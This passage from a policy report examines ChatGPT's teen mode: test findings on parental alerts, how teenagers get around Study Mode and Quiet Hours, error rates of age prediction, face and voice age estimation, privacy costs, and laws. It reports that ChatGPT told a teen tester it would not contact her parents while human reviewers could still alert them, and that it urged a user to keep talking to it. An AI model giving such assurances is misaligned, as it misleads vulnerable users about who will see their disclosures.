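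ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role play that was requested openly, but it had also done so before the launch. It refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie count or help her hide her eating disorder from her mother, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. The rules on friendship had little visible effect. ChatGPT replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" both before and after the launch when told that the user's friends thought the user talked to it too much.

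The comparison cannot show that the teen mode caused any of these changes, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between July and September. Sending the same prompts on the same day from teenage and adult accounts would separate the effect of the teen mode from that of a model update. The Institute also did not measure agreement between its scorers.

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some products it rates, and says it keeps full editorial independence. It showed OpenAI a draft and corrected some factual errors, but OpenAI had no say over the findings.

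### Alerts that may not arrive

In ChatGPT, a parent can receive alerts about a teenager only after they link accounts, and either of them can end the link. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that trained reviewers check serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out. The alert describes the type of concern but includes none of the conversation.

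To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute's testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent. Posing as teenagers in crisis, they talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour. None of these accounts triggered an alert. Accounts that the testers had used for weeks triggered four. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the topic.

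The Institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The older accounts had been linked for much longer, so this delay could explain much of the difference between old and new accounts. Some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, which counts against OpenAI's explanation, but the Institute does not report how many. Under either explanation, a parent who links accounts because of an emergency that evening may not receive an alert.

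Teenagers may also misunderstand how parental alerts work. With alerts switched on, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents. The chatbot may be unable to contact them, but OpenAI's reviewers can. A teenager who confided in ChatGPT because of that answer would have good reason to feel deceived if her parents then received an alert.

An alert can also reach the wrong person. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, who receives any alert. Adults can use a separate feature, Trusted Contact, to choose one person for OpenAI to notify if there is a serious risk of suicide. Letting teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would give them some of the same protection.

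### Limits that teenagers can get around

Study Mode generally worked for testers who wanted to learn. But it offered a "Show me the answer" button in 43% of replies to a 13-year-old during hours a parent had set for studying, and in 90% of replies to a 17-year-old. Testers could also leave Study Mode by deleting a short prefix from their message. Outside Study Mode, a reminder to use it appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT then completed the homework every time.

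OpenAI describes the button as giving teenagers a choice. That defence is reasonable for a 17-year-old checking an answer, but the button weakens a schedule that a parent thought was firm. If a chatbot gave hints for cognitive restructuring in the same way, a button that supplied the finished reframe would need as much thought as the hints, because a distressed teenager has even more reason to press it than one with homework due.

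Testers saw only two break reminders in almost 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats.

Quiet Hours were harder to bypass, although changing the device's time zone worked. This limit has the clearest drawback for a teenager seeking help, because a parent who schedules Quiet Hours to protect sleep also blocks access to the chatbot when other help is hardest to find.

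### Separate products and exclusion

Anthropic allows only adults to use its chatbot, Claude. Users must affirm that they are 18 or over when they open an account. If someone mentions being younger, an automated classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. It has also been developing a classifier to detect subtler signs of age.

Barring minors from Claude spares Anthropic from deciding what a 14-year-old may read, but it gives minors who already use Claude a reason to hide their age. KIDBench found that models adjust their answers when they know a user is young, and a teenager who hides their age loses that benefit. A teenager who mentions school while asking for help with self-harm could also lose their account. Some of Anthropic's protections do not depend on age, such as a banner with helplines that appears whenever a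 classifier detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm.

In November 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s. Without banning them from the service, it steered them towards more structured features, such as interactive stories. A mother in Florida had sued the company, alleging that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide. Structured stories remove most of that danger, but also the conversation that some teenagers had used for comfort. Those teenagers are the users most likely to look for a replacement with fewer safeguards.

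Google and Meta mix these approaches. Google lets teenagers use its Gemini chatbot with extra content protections, and in 2025 it began letting parents give children under 13 access. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 but kept its general assistant open to them. It also alerts parents to conversations about self-harm, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with Study Hours*. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving chatbots, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports.

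Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that all four consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions common in young people, so switching between them may not have helped a teenager much. A purpose-built product can do better on at least one measure. In the Institute's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. But a separate app helps only teenagers who find it and are willing to use it, and those who fear that call may prefer ChatGPT.

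Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argues for the Institute that OpenAI should make ChatGPT adults-only until it can show that its protections work. The case is strongest if excluded teenagers would turn to a person or a better service, and weak if they would give a false birth date and use the adult version with no alerts to parents. Nobody has measured where excluded teenagers go, but most of the young people in the RAND survey who had asked a chatbot for emotional advice had told nobody, so many may have had no other source of help in mind.

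### What a trial of a teen mode would measure

OpenAI now includes under-18 evaluations in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. These evaluations test how well models meet its standards for teenagers in difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. They can show whether a model gave a forbidden answer, but not whether the teenager felt better, told someone or closed the app.

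OpenAI's launch announcement mentions one outcome for users, "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of tools like Study Mode. It gives no comparable result for mental health. Anthropic has published how often Claude responds appropriately in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm (86% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5), but this also measures the replies, not their effect on users.

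OpenAI could test parts of the teen mode without removing any teenager's protections. It could randomly assign consenting adolescents to the current wording or to easier wording with the same content, and separately to replies with or without a safety question. Researchers would ask a factual question straight afterwards to check whether the adolescents had understood the advice. A week later, they would ask about distress, self-harm and whether the adolescents had talked to anyone. They would also need to follow up those who stopped using ChatGPT. Otherwise, a version that drove away the most distressed users could look like a success.

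Suppose that 37% of adolescents tell someone about their problem, as in the RAND survey, and that a better reply would raise the share to 42%. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a change in a rarer outcome, such as a fall in serious self-harm from 1% to 0.8%, would take about 35,000 in each group. Most researchers could not recruit that many, but a company with more than a billion weekly users perhaps could.

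The effect of the whole package is harder to test, because few ethics committees would let a company randomly withhold protections from teenagers. However, OpenAI introduced the features gradually, so if it had chosen the order of accounts at random, it could have compared teenagers who received them early with those still waiting.

Researchers could also compare ChatGPT users a few weeks before and after their eighteenth birthdays. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that teen protections switch off by default when the company identifies a user as an adult, and that any link to a parent ends. The two groups should be much alike, so a sudden difference in how they fare could reveal the effect of the teen mode. However, turning 18 also changes other things, such as access to adult health services, and the result would apply more to 17-year-olds than to 13-year-olds.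 It would still be direct evidence on whether 18 is a sensible age to remove every protection at once.

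## Finding out a user's age

ChatGPT for Teens protects only the accounts that OpenAI thinks belong to minors. OpenAI identifies these accounts through age assurance, a term for any method of finding out a user's age, from asking for a birth date to checking a passport. Every method produces both false positives (adults treated as minors) and false negatives (minors treated as adults).

### Five methods and how they fail

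| Method | What it collects | How it fails | Who can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date or a ticked box | Nobody checks the answer | Anyone willing to lie |
| Age inference | Topics, hours of use, account history, sometimes writing or speech | Takes students and late-night users for teenagers, and has little to go on in a new account | A minor who avoids mentioning school or keeps opening new accounts |
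| Facial age estimation | A live image of the face | Is off by about two years on average near 18, even at its best | A minor who looks older, or who gets an adult to face the camera |
| Identity document | A name, a birth date and a photo | Shuts out adults without papers | A minor with an older sibling's card, unless a selfie has to match it |
| Device or app-store signal | An age or age band from whoever set up the device | Repeats one mistake in every app | A minor on an adult's device, or in a browser that sends no signal |

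Self-declaration is the easiest age check to evade, but teenagers who tell the truth get the protections by giving only a birth date. It doesn't cover people who never sign up. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, points out that people can use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini without an account, so the companies may not have any birth date for them.

With a device or app-store signal, whoever sets up the phone provides the user's age. A parent can enter a child's age once, and each app then receives an age band instead of a document or photo. Since April 2026, app stores in Singapore have had to stop under-18s from downloading dating apps and other unsuitable apps. The stores can establish age from identity documents, credit cards, face scans or patterns of use. The signal is only as accurate as the age check behind it, and a chatbot's website may not receive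 it when a teenager uses a browser.

Companies can combine methods so that most users avoid the intrusive ones. OpenAI asks for a birth date at sign-up, predicts age from behaviour, and requests selfies or identity documents mostly from adults who dispute the prediction.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. It puts anyone who gives an age under 18 at sign-up in the teen version. For other accounts, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, and patterns of use over time. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the person talks about, and Fortune (2026) mentions the types of queries they send.

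OpenAI's age prediction can override a user's birth date, and it can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for a year may suddenly be moved to the teen version. The account keeps working, and its owner receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, its stated policy is to default to the safer version.

An adult who wants to leave the teen version verifies their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. Once Persona confirms the user is 18 or over, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting the user's age. Adults can also stay in the teen version without verifying their age, although some accounts receive a separate notice that requires verification.

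None of the behavioural signals measures age directly. Late-night use could come from a nurse on a night shift, and questions about homework from a teacher. A new account has almost no history, so applying the default strictly would put every new user in the teen version until evidence built up. Tests of accounts registered to adults suggest that this does not happen.

### Minors missed and adults misjudged

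In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* both summarise that report. According to The Decoder, the system made errors at this rate "at times", and about 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week. The figure caused alarm because OpenAI was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, a feature it postponed the same month.

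The rate may have changed since then, and neither account explains how OpenAI knew users' true ages. The figure's meaning also depends on which minors it covers. If half of them had given their real age and the system had identified all of those, it would have missed 24% of the other half, the minors age prediction is meant to find.

The Youth AI Safety Institute found no sign that the system detected minors who register as adults. Its testers used adult-registered accounts over many days, and none switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. If the system detected 88% of such accounts, it would miss two out of two only about 1.4% of the time. The test accounts may have had too little history for the system, or the testers may have used them at times and in ways typical of adults. But a user saying they are 13 is about the clearest evidence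 of age a conversation can provide, and OpenAI could apply the teen protections as soon as a user says this.

Age detection can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who were put in the teen version and resented having to give up more personal information to get out. One wrote that they would cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. These complaints are evidence that the error happens, but they don't measure how often it does.

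### What a small error rate does at scale

Suppose that ChatGPT has exactly 1 billion weekly users and that 100 million of them are minors. If the system misses 12% of the minors, it treats 12 million of them as adults and correctly flags 88 million. The press reports give no error rate for adults, so assume that it wrongly flags 5% of them, or 45 million people. The share of flags that are wrong is then:

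wrong flags / all flags = f(1 − q) / (f(1 − q) + tq)

As in the earlier calculation about wording, q is the share of users who are minors, t is the share of minors whom the system flags, and f is the share of adults whom it flags. With these numbers, 45 million of the 133 million flags are wrong, which is about a third. The result depends heavily on the assumed 5%:

| Adults wrongly flagged | Number of adults | Share of all flags that are wrong |
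|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 2% | 18 million | 17% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% |
| 15% | 135 million | 61% |

Adults outnumber minors nine to one in this example, so even a low error rate among adults produces many wrong flags. For nine in ten flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than about 1.1% of adults as minors.

An unflagged account is much more informative about a user's age than a flagged one. If the system misjudged 5% of adults, only about 1.4% of unflagged accounts would belong to minors, though that would still mean 12 million minors using the adult version.

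### Clues in a conversation

A chatbot inside another company's app may have no account history to draw on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested how well a system could pick out minors from the conversation alone. They generated 8,328 Chinese dialogues in which people sought emotional support or help with their studies. Half the speakers in the 1,665 dialogues kept for testing were minors, but nobody stated an age or a school year, so the system had to rely on clues such as exam timetables and parents' rules.

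One system combines a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with rules and checks. A separate step first decides whether a request justifies guessing the user's age. The system then collects clues and works out whom each one describes, since a user who mentions a maths test may be a pupil's mother. It labels the user a minor or an adult, gives a confidence score, and quotes the passages behind its decision. If the evidence is too weak, it chooses "adult", whereas OpenAI's stated default is to treat the user as a minor.

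The table compares this system with four alternatives. Precision is the share of flagged speakers who are minors, and recall is the share of minors whom the system flags. F1 combines precision and recall in one score. Average precision measures how well the confidence scores rank minors above adults. The last column shows what share of flags would be wrong on a service where only 10% of users are minors.

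| System | Average precision | F1 | Precision | Recall | Wrong flags if 10% are minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained for the task | 0.815 | 0.654 | 0.674 | 0.636 | 81% |
| Gemini with a direct prompt | 0.882 | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.882 | 65% |
| Aegis-Guard, a safety model trained for the task | 0.842 | 0.664 | 0.896 | 0.528 | 51% |
| Aegis-Guard with the rules and checks | 0.874 | 0.785 | 0.854 | 0.727 | 61% |
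| Gemini with the rules and checks | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.904 | 38% |

Only 6% of the speakers the best system flagged as minors were actually adults, because half of the speakers in the test were minors. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. If there were nine adults for every minor, the same error rates would mean that 38% of the people it flagged were adults.

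Catching more minors can mean misjudging many more adults. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of their system that supplied similar cases and other context, the share of minors it identified rose from 90.4% to 92.3%, but the share of adults it wrongly flagged rose from about 6% to 14%. Among 1 billion users, that would mean finding roughly 2 million more minors and wrongly flagging 72 million more adults.

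Ordinary adults may be easier to recognise than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose adults who resembled teenagers, such as university students. But real conversations are messier than generated ones, and real teenagers may hide their age. Some conversations may not contain enough evidence to tell a user's age. Fifty adult readers judged 40 dialogues, most of them chosen to be difficult, and got 72.6% right overall but only 54.8% on the borderline cases, little better than chance. The researchers warn against using the system's output alone for high-stakes automatic decisions, and want people to be able to appeal.

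### Clues in a voice

Young children often talk to a chatbot instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested models that can process audio on recordings of 278 American children aged about 5 to 11. They asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

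The models wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the recordings. Every model that answered judged some of the children to be over 18. The models did worse when they had only the words, as a text chatbot does. From written transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each judged more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13, compared with 11.6% and 2.5% from recordings of the same speech.

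A low error rate per attempt also gives little protection if a child can try again. In tests with background noise, Gemini wrongly classified children as over 13 in 6.1% of its answers. The researchers asked it about each child 27 times, and it classified 67.9% of the children as over 13 at least once.

When a model refuses to answer, the product still has to treat the user as a child or an adult. On six-second clips, GPT-4o was wrong in 42.5% of the answers it gave. Counting each refusal as "child" would lower the error rate to 14.7%, and counting each as "adult" would raise it to 80.1%. A company that reports an error rate for its age checks therefore needs to explain how it handles refusals.

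Faults outside the model can be worse than the model's own errors. For months, a software library garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini, which still returned confident estimates without any warning, putting the children's average age at 36.8 instead of 7.4. OpenAI also replaced one of the models partway through the research, and the new one refused every question about whether a child was over 13. A company would need to keep testing its whole system with voices of known age, including after every update.

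All the speakers were under 13, so the study can't show how often models misjudge adults or 17-year-olds. Stewart and colleagues cut the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and test by treating a speaker as over 13 only when the model's yes-or-no answer and its numerical estimate agreed.

### Faces near the age of 18

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of facial age estimation. Its report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated to August 2025), compares dozens of algorithms on millions of official photographs. On photos from immigration offices, even the best algorithm was off by 2.2 years on average for people aged 18 to 24. Accepting everyone whose estimated age is 18 or over would therefore let through many 17-year-olds.

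A common answer is to set a higher "challenge age". If it is 25, anyone whose face looks younger than 25 has to prove their age in another way. The table shows the results for five algorithms at challenge ages of 25 and 28. NIST counts a minor who passes as a false positive, because its test is meant to identify adults.

| Developer | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 28 | Adults who need another check at 25 | Adults who need another check at 28 |
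|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Incode | 5.3% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

The adult figures give every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, so they don't show how much more often young adults would need a further check. Regula's algorithm classified only 12% of 20-year-olds as 25 or over, so the other 88% would need another check. A behavioural system probably also mistakes young adults for teenagers more often than it does older adults. If Persona used a challenge age of 25, a selfie would rarely be enough to confirm that they are adults.

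Errors also differ by sex and place of birth. One Innovatrics algorithm put the age of 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa at 25 or over, compared with 1.4% of the girls born in East Asia and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. A chatbot that used it would protect some groups of minors much less reliably than others.

Results have improved since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the lowest error rate at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, and that gaps between groups were narrowing. But no algorithm is yet best for every purpose. Singal (2026) explains in *NIST age estimation results* that the September 2026 rankings changed with the weight given to each age, the groups tested, the image resolution and the age threshold.

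Estimating age is also easier from official photographs than from selfies taken by people who want to pass an age check. NIST does not test how the algorithms handle make-up, disguises or attempts to fool the camera. In a one-minute video of one of its researchers, the algorithms tended to give higher ages when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. The August 2025 edition did not include Persona, so these figures show what the technology can do but not how well OpenAI's appeals work.

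### The cost in privacy

To find 100 million minors, OpenAI also has to judge the ages of most of its 900 million adult users. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes the company's admission that this is "a privacy compromise for adults", which it thinks is worthwhile. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) reports that OpenAI promised to put safety "ahead of privacy and freedom" for teenagers.

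ChatGPT's age prediction draws on the topics people discuss, which include illness, sex and despair. Someone who turns to ChatGPT because they are ashamed to tell anyone else may say less if they know that the topic is used to profile them. An adult can stop the predictions by verifying their age with Persona, where that is available, but this means disclosing other personal information. A 16-year-old can't prove that they are an adult, and can only object by emailing OpenAI.

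Identity documents carry a different risk, which is that they can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to settle disputes about age. Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, which limits how much a thief could take. If one in ten of the 45 million wrongly flagged adults appealed over a year, Persona would process 4.5 million selfies or documents but hold only about 87,000 at any time.

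Users cannot verify that deletion. OpenAI now says it receives a date of birth or an age prediction, but never the selfie or the document, whereas TechRadar described the result as a simple yes or no.

In many countries, an adult without identity documents can prove their age with a selfie, but in Italy Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document. Recent migrants, homeless people and anyone who no longer resembles their identity photo could remain in the teen version indefinitely.

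Cryptography can reduce what an age check reveals. An authority that has already seen a person's documents puts a signed digital credential on their phone. When a website requests proof of age, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the signed birth date is at least 18 years ago without revealing the date or the person's name. The website checks the proof against the authority's public key. The European Commission published a blueprint for an age-checking app in July 2025, with plans to add such proofs.

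The method still excludes people who lack documents or a suitable phone. It also proves only that the phone holds an adult's credential, so a teenager could use an older friend's credential. The better the system hides who is behind each proof, the harder it is to notice when many students share one adult's credential.

A company could also check the ages of only those users who want a risky feature. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore, argued in Koh's article that youth safety filters should be the default for everyone. Adults who wanted erotic role play would then have to prove their age, and nobody else would need a profile or a selfie. That works well for a feature most people can do without, but if the filters also removed health information, adults would lose it too.

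### What the law requires

Some laws apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, others require the company to find out, and others depend on what the service might show.

| Law or proposal | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243), in force since January 2026 | Knowing that a user is a minor | Telling the user that they are talking to an AI, a reminder to take a break every three hours, and steps to prevent sexually explicit content |
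| California's age-signal law (AB 1043), due to take effect in January 2027 | Setting up a device, and downloading or opening an app | Operating systems and app stores ask for an age and pass on an age band, which developers must request |
| The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill from 2025 | Offering a chatbot to the public | Age verification for users, and a ban on AI companions for minors |
| Australia's age-restricted material codes, which reached companion chatbots in March 2026 | The risk that a service produces sexual, violent or self-harm material | Keeping that material from minors, with age checks for the riskiest services |
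| The UK's Online Safety Act | Carrying certain content that is harmful to children | "Highly effective" age checks for pornography and for some other harmful content |
| The EU's Digital Services Act | Running an online platform that minors can use | Proportionate protections for minors, without a duty to collect extra personal data to establish age |

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act has long given general-audience services a reason not to find out users' ages, because they have duties under it only when they actually know that a user is under 13. California's age-signal law partly fixes this by treating a developer that receives an age signal as knowing the user's age band. If a phone signalled that its owner was between 13 and 15, OpenAI would have to treat the owner as a minor in the ChatGPT app unless it had clear evidence that the signal was wrong. But the signal is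 based on an age that the owner or a parent enters, and nobody checks it.

A duty to check users' ages pushes companies to collect more data about everyone. Other rules let companies avoid checking. According to Stewart and colleagues, businesses under California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act must either estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The technology industry has fought that law in court since 2022. Britain's data protection code for children offers a similar choice, and the degree of certainty about age should match the risk.

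The British and European rules were written mainly for social media and search engines, and don't fit chatbots well. A chatbot that searches the web can fall under the Online Safety Act, but one that only talks privately to a single user may not. In February 2026 the British government promised to extend duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The EU's AI Act applies more directly and bans AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm.

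Fortune (2025) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors. Stewart and colleagues found that none of the American, British and European laws they reviewed sets an acceptable error rate for age checks. A company whose age check misses 12% of minors may therefore be unable to tell in advance whether that rate is acceptable.

None of the laws in the table requires a chatbot to give minors simpler answers. The closest rules cover companies' own documents. The EU's data protection law requires privacy information to be in clear and plain language, especially when it addresses a child, and the Digital Services Act requires services aimed mainly at minors to explain their terms so that minors can understand them. A company may therefore have to explain in simple words what it does with a 13-year-old's messages, while its chatbot answers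 the same child's question about panic attacks at college level. Companies are under more legal pressure to restrict what chatbots do for minors than to simplify the wording of answers.

### How much certainty each change needs

Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, H the harm that a protection prevents if they are, and C the harm that it does if they are an adult. The protection does more good than harm when:

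pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

In the main example above, a flagged user has a 66% chance of being a minor, so acting on the flag is worthwhile if wrongly restricting an adult does less than about twice the harm that the restriction prevents for a minor. Turning off erotic role play easily meets this condition, but closing an account may not, because an adult could lose years of work and a minor may just move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

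The formula applies only if the protection helps minors. If a restriction harms minors as well as adults, for example by withholding advice on emergency contraception, even certainty about a user's age cannot justify it.

| Change in behaviour | Harm to an adult treated as a minor | Certainty about age needed |
|---|---|---|
| Easier wording, with the original one click away | Almost none | None, so offer it to everyone |
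| Asking about suicidal thoughts, and refusing to describe methods of self-harm | Little, and often a benefit | None, so do it for everyone |
| Break reminders and study hints | Mild annoyance | A stated age or a prediction, with an easy way to turn them off |
| No romantic or sexual role play | Loss of a lawful activity until they prove their age | A prediction is enough to turn it off, but turning it back on needs proof |
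| Leaving out health information | Possibly serious | Strong evidence of age, and a clinical reason why minors should not have it |
| Alerting a parent | A serious breach of confidence | A confirmed link between parent and child, and a person to review the danger |
| Closing the account | Loss of past work and a source of support | Proof, or a chance to appeal before the closure |

A user's remark can justify some of these changes before the account's status is settled. If someone mentions being 13, the chatbot can stop a romantic role play at once, which does little harm if the person was joking. The same remark is not enough to justify closing the account.

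For many health questions, the chatbot can cover both adults and minors in one answer, so the company does not need to know the user's age. A reply about quitting smoking could name the prescription medicines, explain that US regulators have not approved them for under-18s, and suggest what a younger smoker could try instead.
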